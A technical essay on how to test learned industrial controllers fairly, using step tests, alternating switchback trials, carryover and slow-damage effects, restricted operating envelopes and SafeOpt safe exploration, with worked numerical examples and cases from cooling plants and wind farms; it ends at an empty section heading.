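Before the step, engineers should write down the response they expect. Zhu, Xu and colleagues, in *Development and Application of an Integrated MPC Technology*, do this with a table that has a column for each setting and a row for each measurement. Each cell holds a plus, a minus, a question mark or "No", for no effect. Their software uses a fitted response in the controller only if it is accurate enough and its sign matches the table.

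This filter is sensible for routine work, where a wrong sign usually means a bad test. With a disputed strategy, it would discard a result that might prove the experts wrong. Engineers could record two predictions, one from the controller's model and one from the operators, and repeat the test if the result contradicts either one. For the slow pump, the predictions would differ on how fast heat transfer declines, which a one-hour step test can't show.

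### Strategies that need several moves at once

Qin and Badgwell note that testing one setting at a time works as long as the process is linear and separate effects add up. Some processes don't behave this way. Suppose a plant runs one cooling tower with its fan at full speed, drawing 20 kW. Fan power, like pump power, varies roughly with the cube of speed.

| Change | Fans | Chillers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
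| Start a second tower, also at full speed | +20 kW | −12 kW | +8 kW |
| Slow the one fan to half speed | −17.5 kW | +25 kW | +7.5 kW |
| Run two towers at half speed | −15 kW | about 0 | −15 kW |

Each change wastes energy when made alone, and adding the two results predicts a loss of 15.5 kW. Making both changes together saves 15 kW, because two slow fans move as much air as one fast fan for a quarter of the power. Even careful single-step tests could therefore lead an engineer to reject the strategy wrongly.

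Testing every combination of settings is seldom practical. The controller of Luo and colleagues has twelve settings, so even two levels for each would give 4,096 combinations, which would take 341 days to test at two hours apiece. Treating the strategy's whole set of moves as one step is quicker. It shows whether the combination works, but not which parts of it matter.

Software can also move many settings at once in unrelated irregular patterns, then calculate the effect of each. Zhu reports that on one crude-oil unit, single-step tests took about 14 days and led to a controller that performed poorly. Two tests that moved many settings at once took four days in total and covered 13 of the 19 settings, and the next controller greatly reduced variation in product quality. Zhu's company sells the method, and the way of fitting the model changed along with the test, so the case doesn't prove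 that moving settings simultaneously caused the improvement. If the saving depends on a combination of settings, the model also needs a term for that combination, because a linear model assumes that effects add up.

Operators may object to moving several settings at once when a plant has little room to spare. Zhu and colleagues planned to move 17 settings together for 50 hours in part of a Chinese chemical plant that was running 30 percent above its design capacity. The operators were worried and didn't allow all 17 to move together, and the test stopped several times.

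### A model whose predictions ignored the actions

A model trained on data from a plant without step tests can predict well and still be useless for choosing actions. Luo and colleagues had this problem in their work for DeepMind and Google with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. They had less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, and many settings never changed in them. A model trained on these records achieved a low prediction error, but its predictions often didn't change when they varied the action inputs.

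To see how this can happen, suppose the rules always start a second chiller when the cooling load passes 500 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling). The load then reveals how many chillers are running, and the model can predict power from the load alone. Asked about one chiller at 800 tons, it may return the power for two. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes the general case:

predicted outcome(state, action) ≈ average outcome in that state under the old policy

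Such a model predicts the old controller's behaviour, whatever action it is given. The usual accuracy test can't reveal this fault, because the test data also come from the old controller.

Luo and colleagues exposed it with sensitivity tests. They took a recorded moment, changed one action while keeping every other input fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. In one test they moved a chiller's temperature setpoint up and down by half a degree from 42 °F. In another they switched from two chillers to one. Records from a narrow range of weather, sorted by load, showed that two chillers use more energy than one at about 200 tons but less at 800, as cooling experts had told them.

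They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the tests into one score, where lower is better:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / normal size of the change

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, they cut the model's input measurements from 176 to 50 and used separate sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The model still hadn't learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, so they trained it only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although there was about ten times as much data from the old rules. The live trials were too short to measure how much each change contributed.

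The tests are poorly suited to judging strange strategies because the expected values came from experts and records of past operation. A model that correctly predicted an effect nobody believed in would score badly. A step test on the plant can supply the expected value instead, and it also adds the variation that the training records lack. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) similarly adds random noise to an expert's actions in simulated robots. The researchers expected this to make a model more sensitive to actions but slightly less accurate.

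### A saving that reverses after two months

A step test can be precise and still give the wrong sign. Suppose a new setting has a fast effect of −2 on hourly cost, with a time constant of 20 minutes, and a slow effect of +3, with a time constant of 60 days. The slow part might come from fouling. With no dead time, the change in cost is

Δ(t) = −2·(1 − e^(−t/20 min)) + 3·(1 − e^(−t/60 days))

| Time at the new setting | Fast effect | Slow effect | Change in hourly cost |
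| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | −1.26 | 0.00 | −1.26 |
| 4 hours | −2.00 | +0.01 | −1.99 |
| 15 days | −2.00 | +0.66 | −1.34 |
| 66 days | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 180 days | −2.00 | +2.85 | +0.85 |
| Final | −2.00 | +3.00 | +1.00 |

A four-hour test measures an effect of about −2, but the final effect is +1. The new setting starts to cost more per hour than the old one after 66 days, and by about day 169 the extra cost has cancelled the earlier savings.

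The engineers would see no sign of the slow change in the four-hour record. The curve looks flat after about an hour, so they would reasonably conclude that the plant had settled. If the noise is a sixth of the fast effect, as the vendors' rule allows, it is about 40 times as large as the slow change over those four hours.

Repeating the step for 15 days would not help much either. If the setting switches between the two levels at short intervals, spending half its time at each, the slow effect builds up at about half speed, to roughly +0.33, and raises the cost at both levels equally. The difference between the levels therefore stays close to −2, and each repetition makes the engineers more confident in that figure.

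The drift would still be in the raw data, but standard practice is to filter it out. Darby and colleagues recommend doing this before fitting a model, because slow drifts can bias the estimated response. That is good advice for a controller that only has to predict the next few hours, but engineers testing a disputed strategy should also keep the unfiltered record and ask why the cost at the old setting is higher than it was two weeks ago.

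## Alternating trials: comparing the old and new controllers fairly

A step test measures the effect of one setting, but the owners have to choose between two controllers, each of which adjusts many settings as conditions change. The obvious comparison is to run the incumbent and then the learned controller for a few months each, and see which uses less energy. The savings reported from Yokkaichi and from Evonik's dashboard are before-and-after figures of this kind.

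Suppose a cooling plant compares its energy use before and after switching to a learned controller that is no better than a well-tuned set of rules. While preparing the plant in July, engineers correct some badly chosen settings, which cuts energy use by 4 percent under any controller. A contractor cleans the chillers, which saves 5 percent, and cooler weather in September saves another 8 percent. The plant now uses 16 percent less energy than before (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.84), and none of the reduction comes from machine learning.

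Such causes are confounders, meaning that they change at the same time as the controller and also affect the cost. Luo and colleagues met several in their cooling trials. Fouled chillers recover their efficiency when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. Engineers also changed the software that carried the controller's commands several times during the trials. In a chemical plant the feedstock varies too, and a purer delivery may need less steam. Extra staff attention can matter as much as any of these. Engineers watching a new controller all day may notice a stuck valve that nobody had looked at for months, and repairing it saves energy whichever controller is running.

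### Taking turns

Because the controllers take turns in an alternating trial, slow changes affect both. If a contractor cleans the chillers halfway through, each controller has about half its turns before the cleaning and half after. Staff attention is harder to deal with because it can alternate along with the controller, as it does if engineers watch the screens only on the learned controller's days. They need to monitor both controllers in the same way.

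Like regular step tests, turns of a fixed length can line up with the plant's own cycles. Daily turns work well with a weekly cycle because a week has an odd number of days, so a controller that runs this Monday is off next Monday. They would fail in a plant that alternates daily between two products, because each controller would always run with the same product.

Tossing a coin before each turn breaks up any such pattern. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) covers designs of this kind, which aim to estimate the effect of adopting a policy permanently. One controller may still get most of the hot days by chance. Engineers can reduce that risk by tossing once for every pair of days, so that each controller gets one day of the pair.

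Hu's *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) randomises the length of each turn instead. In a simple version, a turn is unlikely to end while the previous controller's effects may still be present, and much more likely to end afterwards. For long trials, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 percent compared with coin tosses at fixed intervals, which reduces the typical size of the error by about 18 percent. The guarantee is for the least favourable pattern of outcomes, so an ordinary plant may gain less. Control-room staff may also dislike handovers at irregular hours.

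Even with a fair order, one controller may get milder weather by luck. Engineers can correct for this by sorting the hours into bands and comparing the controllers within each band. In this invented example, the learned controller has had more of the mild hours:

| | Incumbent: hours | Incumbent: average power | Learned: hours | Learned: average power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild weather | 40 | 400 kW | 60 | 360 kW |
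| Hot weather | 60 | 800 kW | 40 | 776 kW |
| All | 100 | 640 kW | 100 | 526 kW |

Comparing the overall averages gives an apparent saving of 18 percent. Within the bands, the learned controller saves 40 kW in mild weather and 24 kW in hot weather. Each band has 100 hours of data, so the average saving is 32 kW out of 600 kW, or about 5 percent.

As in the advisory trial, the bands should describe measured conditions that the controller can't affect. Cooling load may not qualify, because a controller that sends out warmer water may deliver less cooling. Its hours then fall into lower load bands, where engineers compare them with incumbent hours that also delivered little cooling. This prevents a false energy saving but hides the drop in cooling, so engineers need to check comfort separately.

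### The DeepMind–Trane cooling trials

Luo and colleagues alternated a learned controller with the existing rule-based one each day at two sites. One site was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, during a season when the weather shifted between warm and cool. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after every switch. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers' energy use within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

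These figures are much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Engineers had retuned the old rules while preparing the sites, so the trials compared the learned controller with an improved version of those rules. Luo and colleagues infer that the learned controller would probably save more at an average plant, although such a plant could get part of that saving by retuning its rules. The learned controller kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did, so the saving did not come from plainly worse cooling.

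The paper gives no margin of error, however. Alternating daily for three months gives each controller about 45 days. If days under the same controller still vary by a standard deviation of 10 percent after matching, the standard error of the saving is 10 × √(2/45), or about 2.1 points, and a measured saving of 9 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 13 percent. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and Trane sells building control systems.

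The researchers paused one trial in August. A pause does little harm to an alternating trial because it removes days from both controllers. The saving grew over the rest of the trial, and the researchers suggest three possible reasons: the model had more data, they had fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. The trial can't separate these effects. The new controller also changed during the trial, because the software retrained its model every day on all the data so far.

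The trials were too short to show what each of Luo and colleagues' changes to the controller contributed. They list eight changes, and testing each one would have meant running two versions of the controller through a range of weather. At three months each, eight tests would have taken two years. Small contributions take even longer to measure, because measuring a 3-point effect as reliably as a 9-point one requires nine times as many days.

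The plant went back to the old rules whenever the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, and Trane then had to switch the learned controller back on by hand. Any trial with such a fallback needs a rule, set before it starts, for how to count the hours spent in fallback. Excluding them removes difficult hours from the learned controller's record but not from the incumbent's. Counting every hour under the controller assigned to it, as in the randomised advisory trial, avoids this.

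Part of the saving came from the colder condenser water described earlier, and part came from compensating for a faulty thermometer. At times the sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured as 43 °F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which raised the main reading to 45 °F, the warmest allowed, and reduced the chiller's work.

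If the main sensor was accurate, this was a real improvement on the rules. If it read 2 °F too low, the building got warmer water than its managers had agreed to, and the trial would have recorded the same saving. Because both controllers rely on the same sensor, alternating between them cannot show which explanation is right, and finding out would require a third thermometer.

### Turning turbines away from the wind

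A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, which reduces the output of any turbine behind it. Turbines normally point into the wind, but in wake steering the controller turns the front turbine away from it by up to about 20 degrees. The front turbine loses some power, but its wake bends to one side, and the rear turbine may gain more than the front one loses. The controllers in these trials used angles that engineers had worked out with wake models, not learned strategies, but measuring the benefit is the same problem for both. The benefit needs to be measured on real farms because different wake models can give materially different estimates of it, according to an abstract in WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026).

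*Results from a wake-steering experiment at a commercial wind plant* (Simley, Fleming and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial on two turbines in northern France from 17 February to 25 May 2020. The researchers, from the US government laboratory NREL and the wind farm's operator, ENGIE, could not modify the turbine's own controller. They instead installed a box that added an offset to the wind-vane signal before it reached that controller. A toggle alternately turned the steering offsets on and off. The researchers limited the steering angle to 20 degrees to protect the structure from extra loads, which an energy meter does not record.

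For the wind directions studied, steering reduced wake losses by 5.6 percent. If wakes reduced the pair's energy output by 20 percent in those directions, steering would raise output there by about 1.4 percent. The benefit was large near the wind speed at which the turbines start, close to zero between 6 and 8 metres per second, and substantial between 8 and 12.

The winds during those three months were not typical of the site. When Simley and colleagues reweighted the results by the site's long-term winds, the estimated reduction in wake losses rose by two-thirds, to 9.3 percent. Alternation had made the comparison fair for the winds that blew during the trial, but estimating the reduction in a normal year required this further calculation.

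A much larger trial started in late 2025 on a farm with 21 turbines. The energy company RES ran the trial, analysed the results and sells Dynamic Yaw, the product being tested. *Results of a wind farm wide control strategy* (Torner, Clerc and Warnock, 2026) describes a schedule of 50 minutes on and 50 minutes off. Such short periods suit wake steering because wakes travel quickly. At the French farm, wind at 8 metres per second covers the 300 metres between the two turbines in about 40 seconds. Because 100 minutes doesn't divide evenly into 24 hours, the schedule also shifts from day to day. Over five days, steering is on at any given time of day on two or three of the days.

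RES's *Wake steering at scale* (2026) reports preliminary gains of 0.6 percent for the whole farm and up to 2.5 percent for some pairs of turbines. The target for the whole farm was 1 percent of annual energy. The farm also ran a second method, consensus control, so steering may not account for all of the 0.6 percent.

Steering helps a pair only when the wind blows along the line between its turbines, so months of toggling yield few useful hours. Later slides from RES show that only three of six pairs collected more than 100 hours in each mode:

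| Front and rear turbine | Hours off / on | Front turbine | Rear turbine | Net gain | Gain exceeded with 95 percent probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T11, T14 | 168 / 164 | −0.4% | +2.6% | +1.0% | +0.3% |
| T3, T7 | 124 / 118 | 0.0% | +4.5% | +2.1% | +0.2% |
| T2, T5 | 113 / 112 | −0.2% | +1.9% | +0.8% | −0.9% |

The results for T2 and T5 are compatible with a small loss. The zero for T3 is also a little suspicious, because a turbine that faces away from the wind should lose some power. Simley and colleagues report that some misaligned turbines in an Italian trial even appeared to gain power, which suggests that the measurements were uncertain. *Field experiment for open-loop yaw-based wake steering*, the paper on that trial, notes that field trials do not yet show a consistent increase in energy under all wind conditions. RES used open-source software for its analysis,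 so others can check the method. But RES's own *Validating wake steering with open data* (2026) describes independently validated, openly published results from commercial sites as the exception.

### Carryover after a handover

In an alternating trial, the previous controller's effects persist for a while after each handover, which statisticians call carryover. A before-and-after comparison has this problem only once, because it has a single handover. Heat left in a storage tank, as in the Darmstadt trial, can make the next controller look cheaper to run than it is.

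Suppose that after each handover the hourly cost moves exponentially from the old controller's level towards the new one's, and that the controllers alternate daily. The trial then understates the difference between them by these amounts:

| Time constant of the plant | Using all data | Discarding two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | almost 0 |
| 1 hour | 8% | 1% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 22% |
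| 12 hours | 76% | 68% |

Discarding two hours of data after each switch between controllers is ample for a plant that settles in minutes, but helps little if the plant has a large storage tank. In the cooling trials, water flow settled within about five minutes. Chillers took longer because they could start and stop no more than once in two hours. A controller could therefore take over while a chiller was running and have to keep it on for much of the discarded period.

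Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how quickly the error shrinks as a trial gets longer. They assume that the effects of past actions fade at least exponentially, but they allow the weather and other outside conditions to change in any way. If engineers keep all the data from a trial of length T and choose the best length of turn, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes a trial eight times as long. Without carryover, the error would shrink as T^(−1/2), and a trial four times as long would be enough.

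Discarding data after each turn begins can bring the rate back to nearly T^(−1/2), but only if the controllers' difference is about the same in the discarded hours as in the rest. If handovers always happen at midnight, a trial that discards two hours never compares the controllers between midnight and 2 a.m. Hu and Wager bound the resulting error by

Ψ · b / l

where b is the discarded time, l is the length of a turn, and Ψ is the largest difference in the effect between any two times. If the saving varies by no more than 6 points, discarding 2 hours in 24 shifts the answer by half a point at most. When the effect varies too much for this, long turns with no discarded data give the best guaranteed rate for a simple comparison of averages.

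Randomizing the order of turns allows a better correction for carryover. If a coin toss decides each turn, about half the turns go to the controller that was already running, so their opening hours contain no carryover from the other controller. Hu and Wager discard the opening hours after each change of controller and give double weight to those of the turns without a change to compensate. This nearly recovers the T^(−1/2) rate even when the effect varies. The correction can't be used with strict alternation, as in the cooling trials, because the controller changes every turn.

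### Many readings, few turns

Tossing a coin each day to choose the controller produces about 26,000 five-minute readings over three months, but only 90 assignments. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, base their test on the assignments. They recalculate the difference between the controllers for other ways the coin tosses could have fallen. The p-value is the proportion of these differences that are at least as large as the one observed.

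With n turns, the tosses have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2ⁿ. The smallest possible p-value is 6.25 percent with four turns and about 3 percent with five. A trial therefore needs at least five usable turns to meet the usual 5 percent standard, and typically six to test for a difference in either direction.

Carryover makes many turns unusable. Liu and Zhong group neighbouring turns into sections, keep only those in which one controller ran throughout, and discard the beginning of each. Suppose engineers choose the controller by coin toss each day for 90 days and believe that carryover lasts three days. Each section then needs at least four days, and the chance that one controller runs on all four is one in eight. On average, fewer than three of the 22 sections are usable, and there is an 87 percent chance that fewer than five are. Ten nine-day turns would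 give ten usable sections in the same time, even after the first three days of each are discarded.

Engineers have to choose the carryover time before the trial, and Liu and Zhong provide a test to check it. The test can show that three days is too short, but it can't prove that any duration is long enough, because it may miss a weak effect. In their simulations, it also detected effects just beyond the assumed duration more often than later ones, so it is poorly suited to finding damage that takes months to appear.

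### Damage that both controllers share

The usual analysis of an alternating trial relies on each controller's effects fading soon after its turn. Hu and Wager point out that their model excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Slow damage does both, so their model does not cover it.

Suppose the learned controller saves 5 points, where a point is 1 percent of the incumbent's normal cost. It also wears the equipment, so that every day it runs adds 0.03 points to the daily cost from then on, whichever controller is in charge. If the learned controller has run for N days so far, the change in cost compared with the incumbent on undamaged equipment is

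- on the incumbent's days: 0.03·N
- on the learned controller's days: −5 + 0.03·N

As in the repeated step test, the slow effect is almost equal on both sides, so it cancels when engineers subtract one side from the other. If the learned controller runs continuously for T days, N grows from 0 to T, and the average saving is 5 − 0.03·T/2.

| Trial | Average saving (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Daily alternation, 90 days | about 5.0 |
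| Daily alternation, one year | about 5.0 |
| Continuous run, 90 days | 3.65 |
| Continuous run, one year | about −0.5 |

The 5.0 is a correct measure of which controller is cheaper today, with the equipment in its present condition. But the owners want to know what happens if they adopt the learned controller. After about 167 days it costs more per day than the incumbent would have, and after 333 days these extra costs have cancelled all its earlier savings. Randomizing the order or running the alternating trial for longer doesn't change the 5.0, and discarding the two hours of data after a handover can't remove wear.

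Longer turns can make the result depend on which controller goes first. If the incumbent runs for 45 days and the learned controller for the next 45, the measured saving is 4.3 points. In the opposite order it is 5.7 points, because the incumbent runs on equipment that the learned controller has already worn.

The damage again appears in the raw data as a gradual rise in cost. After 90 days of alternation, the learned controller has run for 45 days and raised the cost of running either controller by 1.35 points, a drift of 0.015 points a day. But if costs vary from day to day by a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier calculation, the standard error of a trend fitted to 90 days is about 0.04 points a day, nearly three times the drift. The seasonal change in cost would probably be larger than both.

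Sometimes the trial shows no trace of the damage the new controller causes, because the old controller reverses it. In the river-water plant, a day at full pump speed might wash out the silt from a day of slow pumping. The exchanger would then stay clean throughout the trial and begin to foul only after the plant switched to slow pumping permanently.

The same cancellation can hide a benefit. A controller that uses slightly more electricity to protect the compressors looks worse than the incumbent, because the incumbent also costs less to run on its days when the compressors are in better condition. In the cooling trials, any wear that colder condenser water caused in the tower fans would have affected both controllers, so the reported figures of 9 and 13 percent do not account for it.

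### Parallel units and long runs

A plant with two similar heat exchangers can assign one to each controller for several months. Both exchangers then face the same weather, but each accumulates only the damage caused by its own controller. In the example, the saving would shrink from 5 points on the first day to 2.3 on the ninetieth, which would warn the engineers of the damage.

The two exchangers may differ in age, fouling or sensor accuracy, so engineers should first run both under the incumbent and measure the difference. They should then toss a coin to decide which exchanger gets the learned controller. One pair is still very little evidence, because a single coin toss can't give a p-value below one half. Reaching the 5 percent level takes at least five pairs, by the same counting as for turns.

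Parallel units can also affect each other if they share equipment. If the learned controller makes shared cooling towers produce colder water, the chiller run by the old controller also uses less power, and the comparison understates the saving. Bojinov and colleagues describe the same problem in ride-hailing, where a new pricing rule for some drivers changes how the rest behave. This is a main reason companies switch a whole city between rules instead.

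Where there is only one unit, engineers can run the learned controller and return to the incumbent for one day a fortnight. They can estimate the learned controller's immediate saving at that time by comparing each incumbent day with the days around it. The 26 incumbent days in a year also help them track the condition of the equipment, since the controller is the same each time. With a full year of data from both controllers, the standard error of the trend falls to about 0.005 points a day if the days vary independently, which is small enough to reveal a drift of nearly 0.03 points a day. A full year of data also begins and ends in the same season.

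A rising trend shows that the equipment is getting worse, but not that the learned controller caused it. Ordinary ageing, dirtier feedstock or a missed cleaning could also be responsible. To rule these out, engineers need to know how fast the equipment deteriorated in earlier years under the incumbent, but this is again a before-and-after comparison, with the same confounders. They could instead alternate the controllers over whole maintenance cycles, cleaning the exchanger before every handover. At one cleaning a year, the minimum of five turns takes five years.

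## Restricted operating envelopes and how they change the strategy

A trial long enough to reveal slow damage leaves the learned controller in charge for months. Engineers can limit the potential harm by restricting the controller's operating envelope, as Google did when it narrowed the limits on its data-centre cooling controller. But a strategy confined to an envelope may behave quite differently from the one engineers set out to test.

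Envelopes combine several kinds of limit. At the river-water plant they might be:

| Limit | Example | What the trial could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting range | Pump speed from 90 to 100 percent | Silt that settles only below 90 percent |
| Rate of change | At most 1 percentage point every five minutes | Savings that depend on quick changes |
| Hours | Weekdays from 8:00 to 16:00, when engineers are present | Cheap electricity at night |
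| Season | November to March | Slime that grows in warm water |
| Equipment | One of two heat exchangers | Problems that arise when both run slowly |

Suppose electricity is expensive for one hour each evening, and the learned controller would slow the pump by 20 points for that hour. Under the rate limit in the table, the pump has slowed by only 12 points when the hour ends. It then takes another hour to return to full speed, so half of the slow running happens when electricity is cheap.

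Software can check all of these limits before sending a command, which it cannot do for a limit on an outcome such as product temperature. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls safety straightforward when the limits on settings are known in advance, and treats learning which settings are safe as the main challenge.

### Clipping, masking and retraining

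Suppose the learned controller would shift a setting by 6 units, but the limit is 2. Clipping replaces the 6 with the nearest allowed value, 2, and leaves the controller itself unchanged.

With masking, the software removes the forbidden options before the controller chooses. The controller then picks whichever allowed option its model rates best, which could be a shift of 2, a shift of 1 or no shift. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues worked this way, and the 81 fixed combinations at the ETA Research Factory were a coarse version of masking. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) masked options while tuning eight settings of a particle accelerator at Los Alamos (*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*). Their software gave a score of minus infinity to any candidate that would change a setting by 0.2 units or more in one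 step, so the optimiser could never choose it.

Engineers can also retrain the controller in a simulator that includes the limits. The controller then learns the best strategy within those limits, which may have little in common with the original.

In each case the trial tests the controller and its limits together. For clipping, this can be written as

π_trial(x) = P( π(x) )

where π is the learned policy, x is the state of the plant and P is the rule that moves an action to the nearest allowed value. The costs and the wear that engineers measure belong to π_trial. If the controller proposes values beyond the limit for 90 percent of the trial, the plant spends 90 percent of the trial sitting at the limit, and a fixed rule could have done the same. The software should therefore log the proposed action beside the applied one. A controller with internal memory also needs to receive the applied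 action, or its memory can drift as it does in shadow mode.

### A loss at 2 that becomes a saving at 6

Suppose that shifting a setting by x changes the plant's running cost by

f(x) = 2x − 0.4x² percent

where a positive result is a loss. Costs can follow roughly this shape when a small shift makes one machine work harder and a large shift lets the plant switch another machine off. The last column of this table shows a second plant, where every sign is reversed:

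| Shift x | Cost change, first plant | Cost change, second plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.6% | −1.6% |
| 2 | +2.4% | −2.4% |
| 2.5 | +2.5% | −2.5% |
| 4 | +1.6% | −1.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.4% | +2.4% |

In the first plant, a controller clipped to a shift of 2 loses 2.4 percent, so the engineers would probably reject a strategy that saves 2.4 percent at the intended shift of 6. With masking, if the controller's model has the right curve, the controller makes no shift because every allowed shift costs money, and the trial shows no difference between the new controller and the old one.

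A controller in the second plant might also propose a shift of 6 if its simulator is wrong. While the limit clips the shift to 2, the plant saves 2.4 percent. If the owners then remove the limit because of that result, the plant starts to lose 2.4 percent.

Engineers could try to predict the result at 6 from measurements inside the limit. If they know that the curve is quadratic and that no shift means no change, two measurements are enough:

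f(6) = 15·f(2) − 24·f(1)

With the exact values, this gives 36 − 38.4 = −2.4. But if each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the prediction has an error of about 2.8 points, more than the saving. The prediction also fails if the curve has a different shape.

Widening the limit in small steps protects the second plant. The saving there peaks at a shift of 2.5 and then shrinks, so the engineers have plenty of warning before the strategy starts to lose money at 5. In the first plant, small steps will probably lead the engineers to abandon the strategy, because the loss grows with each step up to 2.5 and the strategy doesn't save anything until the shift passes 5.

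### Clipping one setting out of several

A strategy that moves several settings together can fail when a limit restricts only one of them. Suppose a boiler burns gas with 10 percent more air than complete combustion needs, and the learned controller raises fuel and air by 20 percent each, which keeps their ratio the same. If a limit cuts the increase in air to 5 percent but allows the full increase in fuel, the air supply is 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 times the original requirement, while the increased fuel flow needs 1.20 times. The burner is about 4 percent short of air and produces carbon monoxide. It would have been safe to make both changes in full or to make neither.

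(Conventional boiler controls usually prevent this by holding the fuel back until enough air is available, but many pairs of settings in a plant have no such protection.)

Engineers can avoid the mismatch by shrinking the whole move:

u_applied = u₀ + s·(u_proposed − u₀)

u₀ is the current list of settings, and s is the largest number up to 1 that keeps every setting within its limit. In the boiler, s is 5/20 = 0.25, so fuel and air both rise by 5 percent and the ratio stays at 1.10. Scaling keeps the proportions of the move but changes its size, so the loss at 2 and the saving at 6 can mislead engineers just as before. Scaling also works only if a quarter of a move makes sense, which it doesn't when one of the settings is the number of chillers running.

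### What a model learns inside the limits

Once engineers widen the limits, the controller has to choose among settings for which its model may have no plant data. How badly this turns out depends partly on the type of model. Leon and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which predict the result at a new setting from the results at nearby ones and also estimate their own uncertainty. The influence of a past trial fades with distance d as

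e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length scale fitted to the data. If ℓ is 1 unit and the trials stop at a shift of 2, the nearest result has a weight of e^(−8), or about 0.0003, at a shift of 6. The model falls back on its initial guess there and reports a large uncertainty, which at least warns the engineers. Many neural networks give no such warning and may return a confident prediction for a setting far outside their data.

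A simulator can supply some of the missing experience. Leon and colleagues trained their model on 2,000 simulated settings, with amplitudes within 3 percent of normal and phases within 3 degrees. Even in this narrow range, many settings lost most of the beam, and they note that the model learned what to avoid from these failures. Collecting the same failures on the accelerator would have been expensive.

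### Widening the envelope with SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that widens an operating envelope as evidence comes in. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next trial.

Let q(x) be a measured quantity that must stay at or above a threshold h. SafeOpt then works as follows:

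1. It starts from a seed set of settings that engineers already know to be safe, such as the incumbent's.
2. For each setting, the model predicts an average μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). These give a confidence interval, μ(x) ± √β·σ(x), where β sets how cautious the interval is. The algorithm keeps only the overlap of all the intervals calculated so far. The bottom of that overlap is the lower bound ℓ(x).
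3. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the steepest rate at which q can change.
4. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or that might help to enlarge the set, the algorithm tries the one with the most uncertain result. It then updates the model and repeats the cycle.

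At the river-water plant, q could be the spare cooling, meaning how much further the cooling valve can open. Suppose the engineers want at least 10 percent in reserve and believe that spare cooling changes by at most 2 points for each point of pump speed:

| Speed tried | Lower bound on spare cooling | Further slowing allowed | Slowest safe speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30% | (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points | 90% |
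| 90% | 24% | 7 points | 83% |
| 83% | 19% | 4.5 points | 78.5% |

After three trials, the envelope includes the 80 percent speed that the learned controller proposed, and the plant has run only at speeds that the rule had already certified.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial stays above the threshold and the algorithm eventually finds a nearly best setting among those it can reach safely. The proof assumes that the seed settings really are safe, that L is correct, that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero, and that q is smooth enough, with a known bound B on its complexity. It also needs very wide confidence intervals. The formula is

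β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial, δ is the accepted chance of failure and γ measures how much the trials can teach the model. With γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, the interval extends more than 200 standard deviations either way, which would certify almost nothing. Engineers who use two or three standard deviations instead get a practical method but lose the proof.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) ran SafeOpt on simulated control tasks with different values of the assumed smoothness bound. When the bound was too low, safety violations were frequent and included crashes of a simulated lunar lander. When it was too high, SafeOpt mostly explored very little or stopped early.

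SafeOpt also can't cross a region that it has to treat as unsafe. Suppose the owners of the first plant in the f(x) example refuse any cost increase above 1 percent. The acceptable shifts are then those below about 0.56 and those above about 4.44. SafeOpt starts at zero, moves towards 0.56 and never finds the saving at 6. Sui and colleagues guarantee only the best reachable setting, since no algorithm could certify that settings beyond the unsafe region are safe from the same information. If the owners could tolerate a temporary increase of 3 percent, every shift up to 6 would be acceptable, because the cost never rises by more than 2.5 percent.

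For a dispute over slow damage, SafeOpt's biggest weakness is that its guarantee covers only the quantity measured at each trial. Hour-long trials would miss the silt, as step tests do. The proof also treats q(x) as fixed, and Sui and colleagues exclude problems in which one decision changes the conditions for the next. Suppose three months at 80 percent speed deposit enough silt to cut spare cooling by 12 percentage points. The reserve could then be well below 10 percent at a speed that SafeOpt certified when the exchanger was clean, and the basic algorithm never removes a setting from the safe set.

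### Safe tuning on real machines

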